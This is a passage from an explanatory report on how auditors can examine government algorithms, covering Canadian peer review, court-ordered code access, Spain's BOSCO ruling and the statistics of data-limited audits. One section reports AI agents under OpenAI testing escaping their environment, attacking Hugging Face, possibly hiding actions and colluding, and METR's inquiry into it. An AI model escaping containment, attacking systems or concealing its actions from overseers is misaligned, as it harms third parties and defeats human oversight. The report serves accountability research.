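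The deletion of the source-code clause appears to have taken effect in June 2025. That clause was subsection 6.2.6 in the 2023 text, and the proposals gave its number to the clause on access to proprietary systems. The secretariat's May 2026 page on the questionnaire cites 6.2.6 for that access, as proposed. Peer reviewers can still ask for the code, but outsiders who want to check the reviewers' work can no longer count on seeing it.

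### Who the reviewer works for

Canadian peer review is structured much like a commissioned audit. The department chooses the reviewer, writes the statement of work and may pay a fee. The guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest, along with earlier involvement in the system and personal or institutional ties. Under the guide, departments should keep any payment fair, document it and, where possible, make it to the reviewer's institution. The department itself decides whether a conflict is serious. If it can't mitigate one, it should not sign the agreement, or should end it if already signed.

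An unpaid reviewer can also have reasons to be lenient. If two departments review each other's systems, each knows the other will soon judge its work. The guide tells departments to "be mindful" of such swaps because they could look biased, but it does not ban them. The temptation to swap reviews is probably greatest for specialised systems, since few teams have both the skills and the clearance to review them. It is unclear whether reciprocal reviews are more lenient, and finding out would require a record of who reviewed whom.

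A more serious weakness is that the guide requires little testing. Reviewers have to check the questionnaire and assess the supporting documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs". Reviewers who read only the documents could have approved the Dutch probation service's OxRec even though its formulas were swapped. Under the Canadian guide, reviewers should also look at evidence of testing, and a careful reviewer with access to the model would probably try some cases. Requiring reviewers to do so would add little time to a review that already takes at least a month.

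The guide also contains safeguards. It recommends choosing reviewers from outside the department. Those who work elsewhere in the public service should not be in a closely affiliated line of business or have worked on the project. Reviewers declare their interests in writing, and their names go on the report, so a reviewer who approves a bad system risks some embarrassment. At Level IV, the two reports must be independent of each other, which makes it harder for a department to rely on one friendly expert.

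Using peers also has advantages. Data scientists in another department already know how government records go wrong and what administrative law requires of a decision. They can question the developers throughout the review. Most importantly, they can review a system before it goes live, which is when Bitar and colleagues argue that reviews, unlike audits, are most effective. The Dutch inspectors were far more independent than a Canadian peer reviewer, but they arrived seven years after the system launched.

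Early access matters more than independence for catching ordinary mistakes, because the department also wants to fix them. Early access matters less when the project should be abandoned. A reviewer chosen by the project's own department is in a poor position to recommend that, and the department is free to reject the recommendation.

### A review of a work-permit model

International Experience Canada lets young people from partner countries work in Canada for a limited time. The immigration department built a model to speed up eligibility checks for some applications. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* shows that the department released its record of the model, including the peer review, in November 2023.

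The reviewers in Global Affairs Canada's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* were data scientists at the foreign ministry. They read the impact questionnaire, an analysis of how the model might affect different groups of people, and the plan for monitoring its quality after launch. They also read documents on the model's purpose, business requirements and algorithms, which described the data it takes in, the logical rules it applies and what it produces. The reviewers were confident that this gave them an accurate understanding of the model.

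The review follows the guide's later advice on independence fairly well, since the reviewers worked for a different department and had their own technical expertise. The documents they used are well suited to judging whether the rules make sense and whether the monitoring plan would detect problems. But such documents can't show whether the software applies its rules correctly, or whether it makes more mistakes for some nationalities than for others.

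A published review also can't show on its own whether the department acted on it. To check this, readers need the department's response, or the questionnaire and model documents from before and after the review.

Other reviews on the portal vary in what they cover. The National Research Council reviewed Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's triage of overseas visitor-visa applications in 2018, a year before the directive took effect. The department acknowledges in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for the system that the review does not cover everything in the directive. Shared Services Canada (2026), the federal government's IT provider, reviewed another of the department's triage systems, which handles visitor records. The public record for a programme that assesses the risk of inbound air cargo includes a *Peer Review Assessment Report Summary* (2026), which the directive allows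 in place of a full report.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada has also published its *Peer Review for Integrity Trends Analysis Tool* (2026). The tool looks for signs of fraud in temporary-resident applications. According to the department's *Tools that protect the security of our immigration system*, only the risk assessment units know when the tool is scanning applications in a particular line of business. The officers who decide the applications see the results of any checks, but not whether the tool prompted them. This secrecy may make decisions fairer, because an officer who doesn't know about a flag can't be swayed by it.

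The department lists "an independent review" among the tool's safeguards. If it followed the usual procedure, it selected the reviewer itself, and "independent" means only that the reviewer had no part in building the tool.

### How many reviews are missing?

Canada has no public tally of how many systems need a peer review and how many have had one. The closest substitute is the number of published impact questionnaires. Bitar and colleagues counted five around 2022, and the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports 22 by August 2024. In November 2025, the government released its first register of federal AI systems. Das and Ahmed (2026) counted 409 systems in it.

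The difference between 22 and 409 does not measure how many departments are breaking the rules, because the directive exempts systems that predate April 2020, systems still in testing, and AI tools that play no part in decisions about clients. Level I systems need a questionnaire but no review. The register is also an unreliable guide to what is missing. The government compiled it from existing sources, including the questionnaires themselves, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions, so it would omit any system that no one had documented.

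However, compliance appears to have been patchy. Bitar and colleagues suggested that many institutions may not have known about the directive, and found that some had published their questionnaires only after launch. The government could respond to breaches with anything from extra training to financial penalties for individuals, but the secretariat had not yet taken disciplinary action over the directive.

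The 2023 amendments required departments to publish both the questionnaire and the peer review before launch. In the fourth review, the secretariat turned to enforcement, proposing that the responsible assistant deputy minister approve a summary of how each system meets the directive and send it to the secretariat before launch. The secretariat would then publish an annual overview, which could supply the missing tally if it listed peer reviews separately.

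The fourth review also proposed closing a loophole that let departments skip the expert review by publishing a system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The secretariat pointed out that a journal's referees were unlikely to assess the full range of technical and ethical questions. The review also proposed extending the directive to parliament's own watchdogs, including the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner, whose systems had been exempt.

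Neither review proposed taking the choice of reviewer away from departments. The directive already provides a way to do so, because its list of permitted reviewers includes an advisory board that the secretariat specifies. Departments can currently choose the board or someone else. If the secretariat assigned the reviewers for Level IV systems, departments could no longer influence who examines their riskiest projects, and reviewers could still start before launch.

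### New Zealand's looser promise

New Zealand's Algorithm Charter of 2020 is a voluntary commitment that government agencies can sign. Signatories promise to peer review their algorithms regularly for unintended consequences and to act on the findings. Each agency decides who does the review and whether to publish it, so the charter offers less protection than Canada's rules against agencies choosing sympathetic reviewers or withholding unfavorable reports.

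The word "regularly" does address a gap in the Canadian system. Canada's directive requires departments to update the questionnaire on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change, but it requires peer review for the launch and sets no date for another. A model can therefore go through several versions while the only published review describes the first.

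## How can an auditor examine secret code and data without releasing them?

Canada's peer reviewers get access by holding a security clearance and promising confidentiality. Auditors elsewhere also use other arrangements, often two or three at once.

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it costs the auditor | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory right of inspection | The audit itself, since the agency can't refuse it; the inspectors' duty of secrecy protects the material | The law fixes which bodies and questions the auditor may examine | The agency stalls, or a supplier holds what the auditor needs |
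| Security clearance | Intelligence sources, and police or military methods | Months of vetting, and no help from colleagues without clearance | Few people qualify, and the government decides who they are |
| Confidentiality agreement | Trade secrets and personal data | Limits on what the auditor may publish | Broad wording can bury the findings along with the secrets |
| Court protective order | The same, with a judge's power to punish leaks | The auditor may use the material in one case only | The judge refuses access, or nobody outside the case hears of a flaw |
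| Reading on site or on a locked machine | Anything that someone could copy | Short sessions, often without the auditor's own software | The auditor can read the system but not run it |
| Public report with a confidential annex | Details that would help an attacker or identify a person | Negotiation over each passage | The auditee gets embarrassing findings moved into the annex |

### A legal right to look

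Each European Union member state appoints regulators, called market surveillance authorities, to enforce the AI Act. The Act entitles them to see the full documentation of a high-risk system and the data its provider used to train and test it, through a remote connection where appropriate.

The Act makes source code a last resort. A regulator must give reasons for its request, need the code to judge whether the system complies with the Act, and have exhausted the tests and checks that the provider's data and documents allow, or found them insufficient. This protects suppliers from speculative requests. But a regulator whose tests reveal no problems will struggle to show that it needs the code, and some errors don't show up in tests, such as OxRec's misclassification of short-term prisoners, which a second error cancelled out.

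Regulators must keep what they see confidential, including source code, which the Act lists among the trade secrets they have to protect. Stricter rules apply when police, immigration or asylum authorities develop their own high-risk systems for biometrics, law enforcement or border control. The technical documentation stays on the authority's premises. The regulator can demand to see it immediately or to have a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may read it.

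The Act also limits who knows that a system exists. Most high-risk systems are listed in a public EU database, but those for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are listed in a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national regulators can open. Journalists and academics can't request documents about a system they don't know exists. The Act doesn't cover systems that a state uses exclusively for national security.

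These rights will not apply to most systems for some time. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare, policing and border control, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

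### Clearance for classified systems

A security clearance is a government's judgement, after a background check, that it can trust someone with classified material. It lets an auditor examine secret code and data without releasing them to the public. But a cleared auditor who doubts a statistical method can't simply ask an uncleared statistician about it, and the government being audited decides who gets a clearance.

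Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) has staff with security clearances and a legal right to see any information that a federal department holds, including legal advice, except cabinet confidences. One of its published reviews examined how the border agency screens air travellers. Airlines send the border agency data about their passengers, and software compares the data with "scenarios", which are combinations of personal traits and travel patterns that the border agency associates with threats such as smuggling or terrorism. Officers then look more closely at the people who match. NSIRA found that the border agency could not consistently justify the traits it used, which created a risk of discrimination.

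The public can read that finding but can't test it, because the scenarios remain secret. Before NSIRA publishes a review, it must consult the departments concerned and leave out anything that would harm national security, defence or international relations. These omissions make mistakes harder to catch. Outsiders could spot the misleading 21% figure in the OxRec report because its method was public, but hardly anyone outside government could notice if NSIRA made a similar mistake with classified evidence.

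### A DNA program read under a court order

A protective order is a judge's instruction that lets named people read confidential material for one case and forbids them to pass it on. Defence lawyers in the United States use these orders to examine software that produced evidence against their clients.

New York City's crime laboratory wrote one such program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), to analyse DNA mixtures. If several people have touched a gun, a swab picks up DNA from all of them, and an analyst often can't separate one person's profile from the rest. The program therefore compares two explanations of the mixture:

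likelihood ratio = P(mixture, if the suspect contributed) ÷ P(mixture, if an unknown person contributed instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means the mixture is 1,000 times as probable if the suspect's DNA is in it. The program calculates a ratio for each of several places on the genome and multiplies the ratios.

In the federal case *United States v. Johnson*, Judge Valerie Caproni ruled in July 2016 that the source code of FST, a DNA analysis program, was relevant and admissible, at least for the hearing on whether to allow the expert evidence. She released it to the defence under a protective order, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer, read the code for the defence. *Declaration of Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews* (2021), a sworn statement for a later case, confirms that he inspected it under a protective order.

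Adams found that the program contained an undisclosed step that dropped some of the data from the calculation. Someone who sees only the final number can't detect this. The program multiplies ratios from different places on the genome, so dropping one can make the evidence against the suspect look stronger or weaker than it is. Dropping a ratio of 0.2, which favours the suspect, raises the total fivefold, while dropping a ratio of 3 reduces it to a third.

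Reading the code showed that the step existed, but not how many results it had changed or by how much. To find that out, someone would have to run old samples through the program with and without the step. An auditor who may only read the code, or may use it only in one defendant's case, can't do this for everyone else convicted with the program's help.

The order also kept the finding from those people's lawyers. Adams could tell the court what he had seen, but the public copies of the defence experts' statements had passages blacked out. For about fifteen months, the order protected software that a public laboratory had written for its own use. Caproni lifted the order in October 2017 at the request of ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, which then posted the code online. By then the program was out of use, as Route Fifty's *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing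 DNA evidence* (2017) reports.

FST was not unusual in this respect. Heimdahl and Matthews (2020), two software engineering experts working for the defence, told a federal court that flaws in FST, in a rival DNA program called STRmix and in breathalysers had cast doubt on thousands of convictions. They said the flaws had often stayed hidden until a court case led to a review of the code. Casting doubt on a conviction is not the same as overturning it, but FST's case supports their main point. A laboratory can run its program on samples of known origin and get reasonable answers without learning every step the code takes.

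### When judges say no

Protective orders depend on a judge's willingness to grant access, and American judges have disagreed even about the same program. TrueAllele, a commercial rival of FST, featured in the California trial of Billy Ray Johnson (not the defendant in the FST case). Its creator, Mark Perlin, called the code a trade secret and refused to show it to the defence's expert, even though the defence lawyer offered to sign a protective order. The judge declined to compel him, according to *Innovating Criminal Justice* (2018). Lacambra (2018) reports that vendors often prohibit independent review and that courts have often denied experts access even under a protective order.

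Three years later, in *United States v. Ellis*, a federal judge reached the opposite conclusion about TrueAllele and ordered disclosure under a protective order. DNA was central to the prosecution's case, and a New Jersey appeals court had just ruled that independent review of source code is critical when someone's liberty is at stake. *Ellis* was the first federal case in which a judge did this for TrueAllele, and the order covered much more than the code (Matthews 2022, *Litigating DNA Software Panel*). The additional material is useful to an auditor because code alone doesn't reveal what its developers intended it to do or which faults they already knew about.

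Courts sometimes accept a substitute for access. In *United States v. Schwier*, the defence wanted to examine Torrential Downpour, a program that police use to investigate file sharing. The *Order re Motions for Reconsideration* (2020) recounts that the court agreed the program's accuracy mattered to the defence but held at first that a validation test run by the government would meet the defence's needs. The court let the defence's expert explain why more testing was necessary. An in-house audit of this kind can show that the program works on the cases the government thought of trying, but the defence wanted an outsider to choose the cases.

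Whoever drafts the protective order has much influence over what the auditor can do. In a 2023 case involving Reactor, a program for tracing cryptocurrency payments, its maker submitted its own proposed order for the source code, although it was not a party (Chainalysis, 2023). A supplier has a strong incentive to ask for tight terms, even if they keep the public from hearing of a flaw.

Two civil liberties groups, EFF and ACLU (2020), argued in *Ellis* that any protective order restricts the public's right of access to criminal trials, so courts must draw it narrowly. For example, a court could keep the code confidential but let the expert describe any error in public. Under such an order, Adams could have said that FST dropped data, and under what conditions, without publishing any of its code.

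All of this depends on a defendant whose lawyers think to ask for the code and can pay someone to read it. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025), in *The Inscrutable Code?*, propose a different route for the United Kingdom, where they consider both Parliament and the courts poorly equipped to scrutinise automated government. In judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, the government already has a duty of candour, which requires it to be open with the court about the relevant facts. They would add algorithmic auditing to this duty, so that judges learn how a system works and what data it uses. This could move much of the burden from the claimant to the government, but only once someone has brought a case.

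### Spain's BOSCO: when is secrecy justified?

BOSCO is a program that decides who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills in Spain. An applicant's electricity company enters their details, and BOSCO checks them against government databases. It returns one of three results: the applicant meets the requirements, does not meet them, or can't be checked. It gives a reason only for the last. Programmers wrote BOSCO's rules to match the regulations, so it has no learned weights.

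Civio, a Madrid non-profit that monitors public bodies, began to suspect errors after rejected applicants contacted it. BOSCO had turned down one of them, a retired widow, although her status qualified her even if her income was over the limit. According to *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), by the open-software campaign group FSFE, about 1.5 million applicants were approved under the new system, compared with 2.4 million beneficiaries under the old one and an estimated 4.5 million people who met the criteria. These figures don't measure BOSCO's errors, because the rules had become stricter, existing recipients had to register again, and many eligible people may never have applied.

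In September 2018, Civio asked the responsible ministry for the program's technical specification, test results, source code and any other documents that explained how it worked. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. The ministry handed over a functional analysis, which describes what the program should do, and a set of test cases, which lists types of applicant and the answer each should get.

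A lower court thought these two documents were enough to show that the program worked correctly. But they describe the intended program, and the running program may differ from it, as OxRec's did. Civio lost in two courts before reaching the Supreme Court. The arguments that follow come from the Supreme Court's judgment, Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025).

The state argued that anyone who studied the code might find a "zero-day" vulnerability, a weakness that the program's makers don't yet know about and so can't defend against. An attacker could then reach connected tax and social security records, or BOSCO's own data, which include applicants' disabilities and whether they are victims of gender-based violence. The evidence came from the head of the technical unit that ran BOSCO and from the National Cryptologic Centre, a government security body, which advised that revealing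 source code makes any program's vulnerabilities more severe.

The Supreme Court could not reopen the facts, so it accepted that releasing the code carried some risk, but it disagreed with the lower courts' conclusion. Spanish law lets an agency withhold information on security grounds only if this is justified and proportionate in the particular case, and the appeal court had not weighed the risk against anything. The centre's advice also relied on a risk that comes with all source code. If that were enough to justify secrecy, no public body would ever have to release its code.

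The judges then weighed secrecy against disclosure themselves. The code contained no personal data. Outside scrutiny could expose weaknesses early and encourage the ministry to write safer software, and the government had already published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, even though health data is sensitive. The state had not described the danger of disclosure in enough detail, and had itself called BOSCO a merely auxiliary tool. The judges also considered the rights of poor households and the fact that an automated system repeats an error in every similar case. Such errors were hard to detect because BOSCO gave rejected applicants no reasons.

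The court's point about scrutiny is less certain than the rest of its reasoning. Outsiders who read published code may report the weaknesses they find or exploit them, and attackers may find a weakness before well-meaning readers do. The argument is stronger for a single auditor bound by confidentiality, who can report weaknesses without showing the code to attackers.

The state owned the copyright in BOSCO and argued that others could use the code to copy the program. The court agreed that public bodies can own copyright in software and that Spanish law lists intellectual property as a possible ground for withholding information. But it held that the mere possibility of unauthorised copying was not enough to justify withholding the code. Copyright exists mainly to let creators earn back what they invest, which matters much less when the government writes a program to carry out a public duty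 and is not competing in a market.

The court added that the ministry could easily reduce the risk of copying by attaching conditions to access. It could forbid Civio to distribute the code or use it for any other purpose, warn Civio of its liability, and have it sign a commitment to limited use or confidentiality. The court's order to hand over the code imposes none of these conditions.

On 11 September 2025, almost seven years after the request, the court ruled that Civio had a right to the source code. Only the code would allow an exact check of whether the program followed the law, so a functional explanation was not enough.

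The court refused to treat intellectual property and national security as automatic grounds for secrecy, but a ministry with specific evidence of a serious danger could still succeed. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026), a Spanish law article, therefore goes a little too far in arguing that the ruling dismantles these traditional excuses. A program that belongs to a private supplier would also be a harder case, because the court's reasoning on copyright relied on the state having created BOSCO itself. The judges gave weight to the absence of any independent authority that checks such programs, so a country with a capable inspector might strike a different balance between public release and confidential audit.

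FSFE notes that the precedent applies only in Spain. A Dutch court case over the source code of the parliament's debate-streaming app ended with the code still secret.

Although Civio won, the government still had not delivered the code at the end of 2025, according to Civio's *Management Report 2025*, which lists enforcing the ruling among the group's aims for 2026. A right of access is much less useful to an auditor when agencies can ignore it without penalty, and the same report describes a wider problem of noncompliance. Civio documented 324 transparency rulings that central government bodies had failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025, and another 942 at regional and local level.

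### Reading on site

An agency can let an auditor examine secret code and data without handing over a copy that the auditor could share. In the strictest version, the auditor reads the code on a computer with no network connection, in a room the auditee controls, and leaves with only notes or a few printed pages. American courts often order this in patent disputes between software companies.

Inspecting a system on a locked-down machine works reasonably well for ordinary code, which an expert can follow by reading. It works badly for machine learning, because nobody can tell from a trained model's weights how it will treat a given person. The auditor needs to be able to run the model, preferably with their own test cases and analysis software. An auditee that restricts the machine too much to allow this can claim to have granted full access while making a proper audit impossible.

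### What happens when the auditor has to negotiate

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited outsiders to examine what the agents had done. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, was unusually open about the terms of its inquiry in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The inquiry shows how on-site access and a redacted report work when the auditor has no legal power to insist on either.

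Two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days instead of the planned two. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had received, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

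The outside researchers could not question the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. The outside researchers had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, but they could ask for data, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 unredacted records of agents' actions and reasoning.

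An auditor who relies on the auditee for data needs a way to check whether any is missing. OpenAI chose the first batch of about 285 records by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers wrote in their draft that the records had gaps, the company invited them back and supplied 1,196 records selected by a simpler, broader search, including some they already had. METR then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked in the records for the action that produced each one. From this it estimated that the records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. Government auditors could use the same check whenever two sets of records ought to match. For example, they could pick benefit decisions at random and look for each one in the log the agency supplied.

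The three researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The researchers found that the model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI provided the computing, worth an estimated $400,000, for free, and METR took no fee.

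OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the researchers paraphrased others. As a safeguard, the researchers obtained the right to state at the front of the report whether the company had removed anything important to the conclusions beyond the cuts marked in the text. They stated that it had not. Any auditor who has to publish a shortened version could ask for the same right. Such a statement reveals no secrets and makes it harder for the audited organization to cut a damaging finding without anyone knowing.

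METR calls the inquiry independent, and its researchers were free to reach their own conclusions. But OpenAI chose them, agreed the questions and controlled the access, so the arrangement was closer to an unpaid commissioned audit. METR's staff say the risk that a report could discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. An inspector with a statutory right of access wouldn't face that pressure, because their access wouldn't depend on an invitation.

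A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have. METR has also said that a full investigation would require more. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks tracing such behaviour to its causes in training could take weeks or months, while narrower inquiries could give the public basic facts sooner.

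Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the six-day inquiry was the only external investigation of the breach. They note that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's law on advanced AI, which covers only "critical safety incidents", defined narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk.

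## How much can an auditor learn from limited data and no view inside?

An auditor who has to negotiate for access may get a table of totals, a sample of records, or permission to send the system test cases and read the answers. In early 2024, researchers and a practising auditor disagreed publicly about whether this kind of access is enough for a rigorous audit.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that outputs alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. A system accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so a black-box tester must guess which ones will cause problems. Outputs don't reveal which component is at fault, and a developer who knows the test cases can change those answers without correcting the fault. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which small change to an input will change the output most,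 look for signs of a concept in the model's internal signals, or retrain the model briefly to see whether harmful abilities resurface. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see code, training data and the developer's own test results. At the time, as far as was publicly known, outside auditors of the leading commercial models had only black-box access and a little documentation.

Within weeks, a professional algorithm auditor replied in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and that finding the cause is a job for engineers. This auditor asks for all the historical data, which show how the system treated real people, rather than inventing test cases. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) called black-box access the minimum an auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence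 about the particular system under audit.

The two sides had different systems in mind. Casper and colleagues drew mostly on image and language models, which an attacker can give almost any input, while a system that scores benefit claims only processes claimants' records. Neither side measured how much an auditor gains from each kind of access, but two later studies did, by simulating audits whose correct results the researchers already knew.

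### Simulated audits with damaged data

Zaccour and colleagues built two models of a kind governments use. One used the records of 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia to predict who would reoffend within three years. The other used survey data on 221,702 low-income people in New York State to predict who had public health insurance. Like Rotterdam's welfare score, both models combined many small decision trees.

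The researchers trained each model on 70% of the records, kept 30% for the audit, and repeated this with 100 different random splits. To look for racial disparities in the parole data, the simulated auditor compared the shares of Black and white people predicted to reoffend. In the health data, it compared how often the model was right and wrong about each group. Because both models had fairly small disparities, the researchers also made versions with large ones by reassigning people's race in the data.

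The researchers first audited all the held-out records to set a benchmark. They then damaged the data in ways real auditors encounter and checked whether the auditor would still reach the same conclusion, miss a real gap, see a gap that wasn't there, or name the wrong group as disadvantaged.

### How much privacy noise costs

The least an agency can share is a confusion matrix for each group, which is a table that counts each kind of correct and incorrect decision. For a fraud score, it shows how many people the system rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, rightly cleared and wrongly cleared. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only these matrices when it investigated the tax authority's fraud model for childcare benefits in 2021. It could not query the model or see its input data, but its comparison of groups later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings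 against the government.

Even totals can expose somebody. If an agency publishes a table in March and again in April, and only one claimant joined in between, subtracting one table from the other reveals whether the system flagged that person. Differential privacy prevents this by adding measured random noise to the published figures. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how much any one person's record can affect what the agency publishes:

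P(published result, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(published result, without it)

At ε = 0.5, including a person's record makes any result at most about 1.65 times as probable. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. The usual method for counts adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero. One person changes a count by at most one, so the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 2.8 people at ε = 0.5.

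Suppose an auditor receives results for two groups of 500 people. The system flagged 200 people in one group (40%) and 165 in the other (33%), a gap of 0.07. If these people are a random sample of everyone the system scores, the gap would be somewhat different in another sample. Its standard error is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 500 + 0.33 × 0.67 / 500) ≈ 0.030

The noise shifts each count by about 2.8 people, and so each rate by 2.8/500, or 0.0057. It shifts the difference between two rates by √2 × 0.0057 ≈ 0.008. (Adding noise to all four cells of both tables, instead of only to the number flagged, gives almost the same figure.) Independent errors combine as the root of the sum of their squares, so the total error is 0.031. The noise makes the auditor's estimate only about 3% less precise.

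The balance changes with the size of the groups, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the group's size while the effect of the noise shrinks with the size itself. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| People per group | Sampling error | Error from noise, ε = 0.5 | Error from noise, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.096 | 0.080 | 0.800 |
| 500 | 0.030 | 0.008 | 0.080 |
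| 2,500 | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.016 |

These figures fit Zaccour and colleagues' finding that noisy tables remained reliable down to an ε of about 0.5 with 1,000 people in total, and down to about 0.05 with more than 5,000. At ε = 0.05 and 500 people per group, the error from noise is larger than the gap.

"Reliable" here means that the noise is very unlikely to change the auditor's conclusion, not that the numbers are exact. With 1,000 people and ε = 0.5, between 8% and 63% of the estimates fell inside the benchmark range, depending on the model and the size of the disparity. Keeping the noise light does not reduce the error from a small sample.

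An agency can avoid sampling error by publishing tables that cover everyone it scored. As a description of what the system did to those people, the only error in such tables is the noise, which would be negligible for a city with 30,000 welfare recipients. The agency should state the ε it used and the size of each group so that readers can do the calculations above. It also has to limit how many tables it publishes about the same people, because the tables' ε values add up.

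Zaccour and colleagues recommend routinely publishing noisy confusion matrices for decision-making systems, but not as a substitute for access to individual records. An auditor with only these tables can't compare groups that the agency didn't count separately, or investigate why a gap exists.

### Small samples can point to the wrong group

An auditor who has individual records and the model's predictions for them can regroup people at will, but needs a large enough sample. In the parole study, the true gap was −0.07, so the model disadvantaged Black people by seven percentage points. Over 10% of the estimates from samples of 1,000 had the opposite sign, as did 25% of the estimates from samples of 500. An auditor relying on one of these wrong-signed estimates would have concluded that the model disadvantaged white people. Such errors were very unlikely when the true gap was large, although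 small samples could still give inaccurate estimates of its size.

These rates are higher than the worked example predicts. With a gap of 0.07 and a standard error of 0.030, the estimate should have the wrong sign only about 1% of the time. With two groups of 250, the standard error is 0.043 and the estimate should have the wrong sign about 5% of the time.

The difference arises partly because the study counted more than one source of variation. The researchers bootstrapped each sample, redrawing records from it at random, with replacement, 500 times and recalculating the gap each time. Auditors use bootstrapping to estimate how uncertain a result is, but pooling the redrawn results from many samples counts the sampling error twice, once from drawing each sample and once from redrawing it. In the worked example, this alone would raise the wrong-sign rates to about 5% and 12%. The 100 random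 splits add further variation because each split produced a slightly different model with its own gap.

For a gap of this size, the simple calculation is therefore the better guide to the risk that an auditor runs with one random sample from one fixed model. The 10% and 25% figures do not measure that risk. But a 5% chance of accusing an agency of favouring the wrong group is still uncomfortable, and an auditor who reports a single number without a margin of error cannot tell a lucky sample from an unlucky one.

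The problem gets worse when auditors combine characteristics, such as when they look at older women with a migration background. Zaccour and colleagues estimate that an auditor needs at least several hundred records per group even when the data are otherwise perfect. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) shows that a subgroup of only a few people may never yield conclusive statistical evidence, however large the gap looks. In an experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a statistical check confirmed a planted gap of −0.15 in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 people and in about 95% when it had 120.

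When a test on a tiny subgroup fails to detect a problem, the problem may still exist. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends recording the result as unresolved and turning to other kinds of evidence, such as the features the system uses, how they relate to the protected trait, and how staff apply the system.

### Missing and artificial data

Agencies often delete columns before they share records, because data protection law requires them to disclose no more than necessary. Zaccour and colleagues tested how this affects audits by removing features one at a time, starting with the least important. The audit became unreliable after they removed five to seven weak features from the parole model's 18, and after two or three for the health model. When an important feature was missing and the true disparity was large, the estimated disparity moved towards zero, so an auditor would understate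 it or miss it.

This happens only when the auditor has to run the model on the incomplete records. If the agency first calculates every person's score from the full data and then deletes columns, the scores and the gap are still correct. An agency that works in this order can protect privacy without weakening this part of the audit. To look for proxies, the auditor still needs the full list of features, even without anyone's values for them.

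Some groups, such as poorer people, may also have less complete records than others. The researchers deleted values of the five most important features, but only for the disadvantaged group. This made a model that treated both groups alike look biased, and it made the bias of a heavily biased model look somewhat smaller. Even with 1% of the values missing, only 72% of the estimates stayed within the benchmark range, though the auditor's overall conclusion often remained the same.

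In a plain-language summary of their study, *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), Zaccour, Binns and Rocher advise taking a disparity seriously even when the data are imperfect, because incomplete data are more likely to hide a disparity than to create a false one. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but their own results show an exception when values are missing unevenly across groups. An auditor should therefore count the missing values in each group before relying on the rule.

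Synthetic data did worst. These are artificial records that a program generates to resemble real ones, so that an agency can share them without exposing anybody. The consultancy Deloitte and the non-profit Algorithm Audit have both presented them as useful for audits. Zaccour and colleagues made 100 artificial samples with each of four generators. In data from one, PrivBayes, models appeared to treat people equally regardless of how biased they were. The other three preserved some of the difference between a mildly and a heavily biased model, but every generator understated the bias. For the heavily biased models, no estimate from synthetic data came within the benchmark range. A likely reason is that generators reproduce common patterns and lose unusual ones, and people from minorities are more likely to have unusual records.

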